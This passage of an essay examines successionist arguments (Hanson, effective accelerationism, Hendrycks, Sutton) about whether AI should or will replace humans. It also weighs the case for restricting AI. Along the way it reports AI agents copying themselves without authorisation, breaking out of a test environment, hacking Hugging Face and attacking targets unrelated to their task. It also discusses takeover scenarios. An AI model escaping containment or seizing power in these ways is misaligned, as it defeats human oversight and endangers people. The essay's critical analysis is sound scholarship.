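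Savulescu has a thought experiment that bears more directly on Page's insult. He asks us to imagine discovering that half of the people now alive are made of silicon. Most of us would probably not be much bothered, and Savulescu infers that species doesn't really matter to us. Grau concludes instead that the everyday idea of a human being was never about chemistry or genes, so we would still regard the silicon half as human. If he is right, a person can be loyal to humans without caring about carbon, and Page's accusation, as Tegmark explains it, does not apply to that person. By the same reasoning, a machine that came to share fully in human life could count as one of us.

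### Whether racists could say the same

Loyalty is an awkward defence of favouring humans, because racists are loyal to their race too. Williams himself compared loyalty to one's species with loyalty to a cultural or ethnic group resisting domination, and he acknowledged that lies and violence often go with such feelings. Savulescu argues that a racist could treat "he's white" as a basic reason that needs no further support, just as Williams treats "it's a human being".

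Williams observed that racists usually justify themselves with false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas people who favour humans mostly offer no such justification. He conceded that this difference doesn't prove that favouring humans is innocent. He was right, because a racist who stopped making false claims would still be a racist.

Family loyalty is a better comparison. Grau suggests that if parents have a special reason to care about their own child, humans might have a similar reason to care about humans. A mother may pay for her son's piano lessons and not for those of the boy next door, but she may not steal that boy's kidney, even if her son needs one. Family loyalty permits extra help for one's own, but not grave harm to outsiders. Racists have enslaved people, driven them off their land and denied them the vote, so their loyalty clearly fails this test.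 Protecting humans from displacement passes it, but enslaving conscious machines would not.

However, some nativists also say that they wish nobody harm and only want to avoid being replaced. A government that prevented a minority from having children to keep the majority in charge would be doing something monstrous, even if it killed no one. Supporters of a ban on machine minds have to explain why the ban is different.

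This is because the government's policy wrongs people who are already alive. It takes children away from those who want them and brands every member of the minority as a threat. No community of machines is in that position today. The danger nativists describe is also largely imaginary, whereas powerful AI may really be dangerous. But these facts could change. If conscious machines lived peacefully among us and wanted to make more of their kind, a ban meant only to keep humans in the majority would look uncomfortably like the racist policy.

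Williams gave another reason for thinking speciesism is unlike racism: oppressed groups come of age when they speak for themselves, which animals never will. This reason applies poorly to machines, because a machine might speak for itself. Today's chatbots can already produce a fluent plea for their own rights, but this is poor evidence that they want any, because they learned to write from human texts and their makers train them in what to say.

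### Hanson's argument that AIs are our descendants

Robin Hanson thinks it is a mistake to compare AIs to aliens. In Quillette, he argues that people have begun to see future AIs as hostile invaders, when they are "literally our descendants". An alien species would already exist and compete with ours, whereas AIs will exist only because humans make them.

To show that AIs are our descendants, Hanson defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of her encode her behaviour and that of her descendants. For billions of years these were mostly DNA, but he says that for at least the last ten thousand years most human "genes" have been in culture. AI developers want their systems to fit into our world, so they are giving them human tendencies, including a taste for friendship, music, law and liberty. The AIs will tend to pass these on when they help to build better AIs. Natural selection produces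 creatures that favour their descendants, even very strange ones, so Hanson concludes that an instinct to fight AIs is misfiring.

Hanson compares the fear of AI to a proposal that nobody should be allowed to leave Earth, in case people living in space one day outnumber those at home and kill them. He thinks that proposal is obviously wrong, because nobody lives in space yet, and anyone who ever does will be descended from people on Earth.

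The argument relies heavily on defining genes widely enough to include culture. Culture can pass to anyone, including enemies. If an army burned a city but kept and studied its books, the soldiers would inherit the city's culture, but the survivors would not consider them their descendants. An AI that kept our music and law but got rid of us would have a similar claim to be our heir.

Hanson also describes people who resist AI as favouring their own generation over later ones. But most of them want their children and grandchildren to have a future, so they are choosing between biological and machine heirs. An exception Hanson admits to his analogy with settling space shows this. He says hostility to settling space might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to living there. Everyone's biological descendants may be badly suited to a world full of machines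 that outperform them, in which case the exception would cover almost the whole human race.

Culture is at least a real connection between humans and AI, since language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But that writing contains plenty of cruelty as well as friendship and liberty, and Hanson doesn't guarantee which of these the machines will pass on. Design is a different connection, which makes engineers responsible for the machines they build but does not make them the machines' parents.

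Upbringing comes closest to what people value in having children. Parents care for a child for years, teach her and gradually let her go, and perhaps humans could come to have that kind of relationship with some machines. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk himself likened AI at the trial to a "very smart child" whom nobody can control once it has grown up, but in whom people can instil honesty, integrity and goodness. Hanson also compares AI to a child, but he and Musk disagree about how worried humans should be.

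### Limits on children who do not yet exist

Sutton has used the comparison to argue against control. He asked the Wall Street Journal whether, "when you have a child," you would want a button to turn them off if they did the wrong thing. Most parents would be horrified. But the child in his question already exists, so the question is a good one for people who want to switch off a conscious machine but doesn't apply to those who want to wait before building one.

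Pausing AI development is more like a couple waiting to have a baby until they can afford one than like locking up a teenager. It would be strange to accuse that couple of prejudice against the unborn.

AI developers also have far more influence than parents over what their creations will be like. If a couple could decide in advance whether their son would be kind or murderous, they would have to choose kindness, and it would be odd to call this mind control. Hanson uses that phrase for the demand that AIs be completely "aligned", meaning that they reliably want what their makers intend. Yet he also reassures readers that the machines are safe because developers frequently test and monitor AI agents for satisfactory behaviour. He therefore relies on human supervision while wanting humans to free the machines to choose what they become. He could reconcile these positions by having people relax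 their supervision as trust grew, as parents do. He would then disagree with many supporters of restriction mostly about timing.

Hanson is right that there must be some limit on what the makers may do. Parents who bred a daughter to want only to serve them would wrong her, even if she was cheerful about it, and a company that did this to a conscious machine might wrong it too.

The comparison with children also leaves out the effect on other people. An ordinary baby doesn't endanger the neighbours, so they have no say in whether its parents should have it. A new AI system may affect everyone, including people who never asked for it, so they have a much better claim to be consulted.

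### Explaining the beliefs away

Each side also has a theory about why the other disagrees. Hanson guesses that recent advances made human-level AI seem real to people for the first time, which triggered an evolved fear of strange and powerful rivals. According to Slashdot, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, says AI researchers have told him they believe the public suffers from "a reprehensible mind virus" that makes it favour people over AI. Lanier has also heard at conferences that having children makes people too committed to the human species, an idea he calls "crazy".

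A fear can be both evolved and correct. Many people fear snakes because their ancestors had reason to, and some snakes are still venomous. To discredit the fear of AI, Hanson needs to show that it is a response to strangeness rather than danger, which requires independent grounds for thinking AI safe. He offers some, such as the steady pace of past progress, but his story about instincts doesn't make them any stronger. He is also selective about instincts, treating evolution as a reason to distrust our fear of strangers but to trust our love of descendants.

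Critics of successionism have a rival explanation. Ideas compete for acceptance, and some spread because they relieve discomfort, whether or not they are true. Someone who builds AI for a living and suspects it may end humanity is in a very uncomfortable position. If she comes to believe the machines will be worthy heirs, the discomfort goes away, because her work now seems heroic and the future looks good. People come to terms with death in much the same way, by telling themselves that it gives life meaning.

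This probably explains some conversions. It does not fit de Garis, whose belief in artilects has left him torn for decades and seems to have brought him little relief. It is also easy to invent an equally unflattering explanation of the opposite view. The fear of an AI catastrophe might spread because it lets people feel they know a very important secret. Such explanations don't refute either belief, since similar ones could be invented for most religions and political opinions.

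The critics could reply that motives matter more when a belief is hard to test, and nobody can yet test a claim about the moral worth of future machines. This is a fair reason to hold such beliefs less confidently, and to be suspicious when an AI executive concludes that ethics requires him to continue his business. People who fear AI have an equally good reason to examine their fear. Researchers could find out whether AI developers accept successionism more often than outsiders who know as much about the subject. If they do, the developers should check their reasoning with special care, but this finding would not show whether a machine can suffer or whether people may put their own kind first.

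## Effective accelerationism and Dan Hendrycks: whether evolution shows what we should do

A movement called *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, now supports Page's belief that digital life is the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI company Extropic, as the podcast Bankless explains. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), also a pseudonym, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which argues that physics favours ever more powerful intelligence and that people should help bring this about.

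Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also expects natural selection to favour machines over humans, but he concludes that people should intervene. Both men think evolution may favour machines, so their disagreement about what to do must come from something other than biology.

### Verdon's argument from physics

Writing as Beff Jezos, Verdon says that when energy flows through matter, the matter rearranges itself to capture more energy and to preserve and copy its own arrangement. In his account, life began this way, and evolution favours the better copiers. Intelligence also spreads, because it helps living things find resources. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that sends resources to whichever of them are most useful to civilisation. Physics supposedly favours each stage because each captures more *free energy*,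 energy that can still do work, and turns it into *entropy*, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless.

Verdon wants people to follow this "will of the universe". He has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and calls himself a post-humanist. Most free energy lies beyond the earth, and he thinks intelligence will have to leave biological bodies behind to reach it. He therefore thinks people should work directly on the technologies that make this possible. He expects later generations to regard our attachment to the human form much as we regard the belief that the sun goes round the earth. He also observes that we would not exist if every ancestral species had feared its offshoots.

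This goes further than Moravec, who wanted humans to guide evolution. Verdon asks them to have "faith" in it.

The notes credit the British philosopher Nick Land with emphasising that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, described capitalism as a process that uses people to build machines and then no longer needs them. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in his essay "Meltdown", and he did not present this as good news for humans. Verdon describes a similar process much more cheerfully, and a reader can't tell from the description alone which attitude is appropriate.

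### What the physics shows

The physics comes mainly from Jeremy England's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He started from a result by Gavin Crooks about how likely a microscopic change is compared with its reversal. A change that gives off heat Q to surroundings at temperature T is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as its reversal, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the more heat a change releases, the harder it is to undo.

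In 2013 England applied this to things that copy themselves. Suppose that a replicator makes copies at rate g, and that copies turn back into their raw materials at rate δ. Then

Q/kT + ΔS/k ≥ ln(g/δ)

where Q is now the heat released in making one copy and ΔS is the change in entropy of the replicator and its materials. To make copies a thousand times as fast as they come undone, the left-hand side must be at least 6.9. For a million times as fast, it must be at least 13.8.

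This is the minimum heat a replicator must give off. A replicator that gives off more won't necessarily do better, and one that gives off far more than it needs to is merely wasteful.

England later used the term *dissipative adaptation* for a broader tendency. When an outside source keeps driving energy into a collection of matter, the matter may drift into arrangements that it absorbed a lot of energy to reach, because those changes are the hardest to reverse. Verdon takes this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. But the exponential in Crooks's result compares a change with its own reversal. It doesn't rank possible futures, whose likelihood also depends on where the matter starts and what barriers it faces. In 2021 England and colleagues reported that swarms of simple flapping robots spent most of their time in the orderly patterns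 where the flapping jostled them least, so driven matter can also settle into arrangements that the incoming energy disturbs relatively little.

The laws of thermodynamics also don't determine how fast a process happens, which is a problem for effective accelerationism because it argues for moving faster. For example, burning a book would release energy, but books can sit on shelves for centuries without burning.

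*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes e/acc's central idea as a principle that favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life, and life-like things such as countries and markets. England's inequality applies to a bacterium but contains no term for intelligence or productivity. Even if the universe did favour whatever produces entropy fastest, it would favour a forest fire over a living forest for as long as there were trees to burn.

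Verdon would presumably answer that a civilisation does something useful with its energy. In his notes, he first writes that matter converts free energy to "more entropy", then that civilisations convert it to "utility". Physicists can measure entropy, but whether something is useful depends on who wants it and for what. By switching to "utility", Verdon adds a moral claim that the physics doesn't support.

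### Whether this would be an evolutionary transition

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out a theory of the largest steps in evolution in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). Their list includes the joining of separate genes into chromosomes, the origin of complex cells, the first animals and plants, insect colonies, and human societies with language. They noticed that certain features recur. Things that could once reproduce on their own can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, and the parts divide the work between them. There is also often a new way of storing or passing on information. In a human body, for example, a liver cell can't live on its own, and only eggs and sperm carry genes to the next generation.

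Not everything on the list has all of these features. Language changed how people pass on information, but it didn't turn them into parts of an organism. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* therefore distinguishes transitions that only change how information is stored and transmitted from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. Such a unit is a whole that natural selection preserves or eliminates as one.

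Present AI does badly on the test of reproduction. Humans have children without its help, and AI systems have no independent existence to give up, because people build and power the machines they run on. People do divide work with AI, but they also divide work with tractors. AI does much better on the test of information. A language model stores a great deal of what humans have written in a form that a company can quickly copy and modify. On that test, AI might count as a transition comparable to language, after which humans remained in charge.

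Machines replacing humans would fit the theory of major transitions worse than present AI does. Mammals spread after most of the dinosaurs died out, but Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did not list this as a major transition, because one group had replaced another and nothing had joined together. Machines that outlived humanity would be a similar case.

Szathmáry, who helped to invent the concept of a major transition, now applies it more broadly. In April 2026 he, the virus biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on *evolvable AI*, meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Its abstract, which The Living Library reprints, suggests that such systems could bring a shift in the "units and substrates of evolution". HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* quotes Szathmáry's warning that, if people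 fail to act, there may be a new major transition in which AI replaces or at least dominates humans.

Merger, or a very close symbiosis, would fit the original criteria better. In 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, compares this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that produced complex cells. One of these microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. Its descendants live in almost every animal cell, but they have lost most of their genes and can't survive outside the cell. The mitochondrion has done extremely well in evolutionary terms, but few people would want to be in the same position in a partnership with AI.

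A press release about the same work, carried by the German science news service idw, notes that many transitions involved a loss of autonomy. It adds that the outcome for humans and AI will depend less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship. So even in the kind of transition that best deserves the name, people still have decisions to make about its terms, and restricting AI development is one way to make them.

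### Hendrycks's argument from selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AIs can meet these conditions without genes, because companies want different AI agents for different jobs, developers build new systems by modifying or imitating old ones, and customers adopt some systems much more widely than others.

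Meeting these conditions isn't alarming in itself. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, and Adleman (2024), in *Darwin Turing Dawkins*, extends the struggle for existence to Hamlet's soliloquy, which survives in books, brains and computers. The danger, Hendrycks argues, is that competition will favour selfish AI. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps something spread at the expense of others, whether intentionally or not. Such systems could become common without anybody wanting them. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options, so it will probably make more money, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, if a firm has to drop one of two AI systems, it will drop the one it can easily switch off and keep the one it has built its daily operations around.

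Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They created twenty agents from one language model, each with slightly different standing instructions, and gave them all the same sums with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose instructions were an altered copy of a successful agent's. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each *token*, a small chunk of text, that they wrote. An agent that used 309 tokens a round, the average at the start, would lose 209 units each round and go bankrupt in the fifth.

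After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37 to 94 per cent in the first market. In the second it had fallen from 37 to 10 per cent, although nobody had rewarded wrong answers. The second market charged for tokens, and working through a sum takes tokens, so the agents that did so were eliminated. The agents did not know the payment rules and received no feedback, so they can't have been scheming. In eight of the ten runs of the second market, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

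The experiment shows that selection can spread a bad trait that nobody chose, but not that it produces agents that exploit people, since these agents only became cheap to run and useless. The results are also mildly encouraging for regulators, because agents penalized for their mistakes became very accurate.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks Hendrycks is wrong about selfishness because people breed AI much as they breed dogs. *The Selfish Machine*, which he wrote with Simon Friederich, accepts that highly intelligent AI could be gravely dangerous if it "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. But at present developers keep obedient and helpful systems and retrain those that misbehave. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry adds that having many selectors does not make selection blind. Thousands of medieval farmers, for example, bred crops without a central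 plan.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the traits people bred into animals, such as fur colour, didn't help the animals escape. Developers are breeding AI for intelligence, which might help it escape. Boudry answers that chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster but have not become harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only play chess, whereas companies now sell agents that write software and operate computers. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other computers without authorisation. A reader of Boudry's next essay, *What Does AI Want?*, brought up the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Neither example is a case of evolution, as Müller and his co-authors acknowledge about theirs, but both suggest that AI is harder to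 contain than domesticated animals.

Copying software is also only part of reproduction. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, written by a biologist, recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The biologist replies that this can't happen unless computers learn to replicate entirely without human help. They would presumably have to make their own chips and electricity, so for now people could stop any such evolution by no longer supplying either.

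Despite their differences, the two sides recommend similar policies. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and his co-authors want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction, because partial control would favour whatever escapes it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) points out that regulators would first need a measurable way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to require such controls. All of these writers take evolution seriously, but none of them thinks that people should let AI evolve by itself.

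### From "is" to "ought"

Verdon uses evolution both to predict what will happen and to argue for what we should do, and the second use requires a further step. In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining how.

The biologist T. H. Huxley defended Darwin so fiercely that he became known as Darwin's bulldog, but he denied that people could learn how to live from natural selection. In "Evolution and Ethics", a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893, he said that the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist. Evolution may explain how people came to have kind impulses, but it explains their cruel ones equally well, so people can't use the explanation to decide which to act on.

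Huxley also thought that "survival of the fittest" had misled people because "fittest" sounds like "best". He pointed out that if the climate became cold enough, the fittest plants might be nothing but lichens and microscopic algae. He concluded that society makes moral progress by "combating" the cosmic process, which is nearly the opposite of following the will of the universe.

Ten years later, in *Principia Ethica*, the philosopher G. E. Moore made a more precise objection to Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who had coined the phrase. Spencer often wrote as though "more evolved" conduct were simply better conduct. Moore argued that it is always a mistake to define "good" as any natural property, and called this mistake the *naturalistic fallacy*. Someone who knows that a thing has a given natural property can still sensibly ask whether the thing is good. If "good" just meant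 "more evolved", asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be as silly as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. But that is a sensible question, and so is whether a civilisation that uses more energy is better.

Moore noticed that Spencer sometimes argued instead that more evolved conduct is better because it produces more pleasure. But if that is the reason, pleasure is what matters, and evolution is valuable only when it produces pleasure.

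Moore's argument has a well-known weakness. Before chemists discovered what water is made of, people could sensibly ask whether it was H₂O, even though it was H₂O all along. Verdon could similarly claim to have discovered that goodness is the efficient capture of energy, rather than defining it that way. But chemists had experiments to support their claim. The nearest equivalent in ethics is to check whether a theory gives sensible answers in cases where people are already confident, and Verdon's does not. A reader commenting on his notes imagines a doctor who won't treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients for younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that doesn't justify refusing to treat her.

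### Whether the direction of evolution is evidence of value

A more modest defence avoids Moore's objection. On this view, "evolved" doesn't mean "good", but the direction of evolution is evidence about where value lies. For most of the earth's history its only life was microbes, and now there are dogs that enjoy a walk and people who write novels. If past increases in intelligence made life so much richer, it is reasonable to expect that the next one will too. Verdon's remark about species that feared their own offshoots and de Garis's story about the bacteria both have some force when understood this way.

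Moore also considered this possibility, and replied that people would first have to settle what is better. Parasites show why this is necessary. Hendrycks describes the lancet liver fluke, which takes control of an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. *Sacculina*, a relative of the barnacles, has lost its legs and gut. It grows through a crab's body like roots, and the crab cares for the parasite's eggs instead of its own.

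Evolution produced these creatures as well as novelists, and through it cave fish lost their eyes and many island birds lost the ability to fly. It has gone in many directions. Anyone who calls the one that led to intelligence *the* direction has already decided that intelligence is what matters, so the direction can't then be evidence that it does.

The other difficulty is extinction, since more than 99 per cent of the species that ever lived are probably gone. A disaster can have good results without being something that anyone ought to bring about or allow. An accelerationist could point out that extinction has sometimes turned out well, since humans might never have evolved if an asteroid had not helped to kill off the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Yet in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to test whether people could deflect one, and it would be strange to object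 to that test because the next big impact might lead to something better than us.

The argument also needs evidence about machines that may have no feelings. The intelligent animals we know have feelings, so we can't learn from their history what happens when such machines become more intelligent. Verdon says we needn't worry about "zombie" intelligence, because conscious minds will outcompete unconscious ones. He gives no evidence for this, and chess programs, which presumably feel nothing, already beat the best human players.

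Hendrycks needs evolution only to predict that competition will tend to produce AI systems that harm people. He takes it for granted that harming people is bad. The existence of liver flukes doesn't prove that everything evolution produces is bad, but his argument doesn't depend on that claim. If Boudry is right that the prediction is wrong, Hendrycks loses this reason for intervening, though there could be others.

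Hendrycks adds that unrestrained selection might be bad for the machines as well. In nature, competition has used enormous resources to produce claws, armour and poisons, often without leaving any species better off than its ancestors. AI systems that kept evolving this way could end up in permanent conflict, and they would suffer if they could feel, so successionists also have a reason to limit that competition.

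### What it would mean to interfere

People who think AI is the next stage of evolution sometimes say that regulators would be interfering with it. In 1894 Huxley added an introduction to his lecture describing a walled garden, where a gardener pulls up weeds and protects plants that would die outside the wall. Huxley admitted that this gardener is himself part of nature, "as purely a product of the cosmic process, as the humblest weed". Humans evolved to be cautious as well as ambitious, and to make rules for one another. A parliament that bans a technology is using those evolved abilities.

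If "evolution" includes everything that evolved creatures do, it includes a ban on AI, as Butler's remark about selection implied. If it includes only what happens without deliberate human choice, then building AI also interferes with it, as do ordinary choices such as wearing glasses. Natural selection has no aims that a ban could thwart, so the accusation does not make sense.

Verdon's theory makes the accusation harder to sustain. If states are meta-organisms, passing laws is one way they adapt. His better complaint is that regulators rely on crude models of societies too complicated to predict, and that information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy. This may well be true of many rules, but it is an ordinary argument about the competence of governments. It is also an equal problem for acceleration, because a society too complicated for anyone to foresee the effects of a regulation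 is also too complicated for anyone to foresee that building AI as fast as possible will turn out well.

Verdon also says that regulation suppresses the variety a population needs to adapt. He cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. "Fitness" here means only success in leaving copies, so the theorem applies to harmful things like spam as well as useful ones like medicine. Hendrycks cites the same theorem to explain why AI populations may adapt well.

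The major transitions depended on limits to competition. Worker honeybees eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, which leaves reproduction almost entirely to the queen. Cells in an animal's body have to stop dividing when the body needs them to, and some have to die. Adleman gives the example of the webbing between an embryo's fingers, which disappears because its cells kill themselves. Cancer consists of cells that escape such controls and multiply as fast as they can. Anyone who took these transitions as a model for the future of humans and AI should expect strict rules about what may copy itself, which is roughly what Müller and colleagues are asking for.

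## Richard Sutton and the slowdowns of 2026: whether the transition can be stopped

Verdon says that physics favours the machines. Richard Sutton also expects machines to succeed us, but he argues from more ordinary facts about human beings, who disagree with one another and rarely leave a powerful invention alone. In 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, four reasons to think that succession is inevitable:

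1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton predicts "succession to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans", so his prediction would also come true if people with computers in their heads were in charge. He also says that some of the possible outcomes are bad. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument and still worried about what would follow. His position was consistent, because the argument leaves open whether humans will survive.

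### Whether the steps hold

Sutton is right that nobody governs the world, but people can restrict one technology without agreeing about everything else. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox while pointing nuclear missiles at each other, and every member of the United Nations has joined the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Advocates of restriction think governments could reach a similar agreement about AI. They may be wrong, but the lack of a world government doesn't show that they are.

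A better reason for doubt is that governments are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Governments might agree to restrict AI only once it has become too powerful to restrict. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on a treaty, but also a reason to slow AI down early, while institutions can still catch up.

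Sutton also has some influence over whether the first step of his argument is true. "We just have to resist the calls for centralised control," he told an audience in Singapore, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). Nobody would need to resist coordination if it were impossible. If coordination fails because enough people took his advice, they will have helped cause the outcome he calls inevitable.

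The second step is probably true, but "eventually" could mean a long time. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* gives his odds for something like human-level AI as one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. In Singapore he said that superintelligent agents would take several decades. He also thinks that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are a dead end because they imitate human writing and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. He ought therefore to be fairly relaxed about most of the restrictions now under discussion. If language models are a "momentary fixation", as he put it in Singapore, a pause in training them would hardly delay the transition and might free some researchers to work on something better. He could reply that a cap on computing power would hold back his preferred systems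 too.

His third step is a prediction about what people will choose, but OpenAI's leaders say they might choose otherwise. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, says they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future by building it. Nobody should rely too heavily on this promise, since the company is still building increasingly capable models. But it would be strange for its leaders to make the promise if they thought stopping was impossible.

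The fourth step, from intelligence to power, needs an argument that Sutton doesn't give. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objected to treating intelligence as a matter of dominance. He said that history contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is hard to believe, since humans hunted the moa and the great auk to extinction. But within our own species the cleverest people seldom rule. Politicians, for example, decided where to drop the atomic bomb that physicists had built. Power depends on owning things and having other people obey your orders, and a brilliant mind with no money or body would have to get that property and obedience from someone else.

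AI might gain power through the handover that Dean Ball imagines, in which companies give it control because doing so makes them more money. But that route depends on the law. Legislators could, without delaying research, forbid AI systems to own property, sit on boards or command troops. The fourth step of Sutton's argument might then fail even if the other three held.

Sutton's argument might still succeed if machines took power that nobody had given them. Amodei (2026) offers some evidence for this worry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which describes how the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He feared in September that such a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. So the people who want to slow AI down have supported Sutton's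 fourth step better than he has. They accept that superintelligent machines may well end up with power, and conclude that humans should be very careful about building them.

### From replicated to designed beings

Sutton places this argument within a history of the universe in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. He calls people, animals and plants replicators because they can make copies of themselves without really understanding them. Parents, for example, can have an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Designers understand what they make, so they can alter it in new ways and at different speeds. In time, he says, AIs will design other AIs, and replication may no longer matter. Sutton calls this "a major transition" and thinks we should be proud of it.

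By Sutton's own definition, though, today's AI systems are closer to replicated beings than designed ones. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a language model until its answers improve, and they can copy the result in minutes, but nobody fully understands how it works. OpenAI's leaders say that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The systems Sutton prefers would keep learning from their own experience after they left the laboratory, so their designers would know even less about what was in them. Calling language models a detour therefore would not resolve the problem. Sutton himself describes an AI that might send out copies to study different subjects and then absorb what they had learned. He warns that "you can lose your mind this way," because the new material could contain viruses or hidden goals.

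If this transition would be special because we would understand our successors, people who slow AI development to study how AI works are helping to bring it about.

### Central control and voluntary change

Sutton's main objection to restriction is political. BetaKit reports that he gave examples of calls for "centralized control" of AI in a 2025 speech in Edmonton, such as letters asking for a pause, demands that AI share people's goals, and limits on computing power. He compared them to tariffs, economic sanctions and controls on speech, and said that fear is behind all of them. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals work together because they all benefit. According to NUS News, he has warned that central authorities may abuse their power, become authoritarian or burden everyone's lives with "sclerotic friction".

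This fear is reasonable, because governments have often kept powers they took in an emergency. Restriction might also concentrate power in companies. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports that critics say a slowdown could entrench the leading laboratories just as many others are trying to catch up. But the industry has hardly become decentralised without restriction. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) observes that two American companies dominate the most advanced AI. Anyone who worries about concentrated power should worry about those companies' executives as well as about regulators.

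An agreement between rival laboratories to slow down together would also fit Sutton's description of decentralised cooperation well, because the laboratories have different goals and would all benefit. Sutton admits that humans often "suck" at cooperation, which is presumably why some people who want such an agreement also want a law to enforce it.

Sutton made a more important concession at the end of the interview. After Patel compared shaping an AI's values to bringing up a child, Sutton said that people should perhaps also want change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. But people can accept a change voluntarily only if they can refuse it, and they cannot refuse a transition that will happen whatever they want.

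He may have meant that no individual should be forced to have an implant or use a chatbot. But a person who avoided both would still have to live in a world that superintelligent machines controlled, so her consent to that would matter too. The dispute over handing control to AI is about whose consent is needed. Sutton says he is open to change because he thinks the state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s could have agreed that the tsar was doing badly and still wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. A pause in AI development would give people time to learn what kind of change AI would bring.

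### Inevitability and blame

Nobody can be guilty of preventing a transition that nobody can stop. But if restricting AI development can prevent it, letting it happen is a choice, and the people who make that choice need to explain why it is right, not argue that the transition was coming anyway.

Sutton rarely blames anyone, but he does draw a moral conclusion from inevitability. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he says that AI can be viewed as the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But death is inevitable too, and we don't conclude that we should embrace it or that doctors are wrong to postpone it. Inevitability is also a poor reason for pride, because people are usually proud of things that might not have happened without them.

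An event can be inevitable because human choices cannot affect it, as with an asteroid that nobody can deflect, or because people are practically certain to choose it. Somebody will almost certainly drive home drunk this Christmas, but that prediction does not excuse any driver who does. Sutton's steps are also predictions about what people will choose. If the transition happens, researchers, investors and governments will have brought it about, and they will be responsible for it.

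An AI company may object, with some justification, that if it stopped, a competitor would carry on. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a laboratory that pauses alone will fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. It concludes that leading laboratories in several countries should pause together, under conditions that outsiders can verify. If every company instead continues because it expects the others to, together they cause the outcome they call inevitable.

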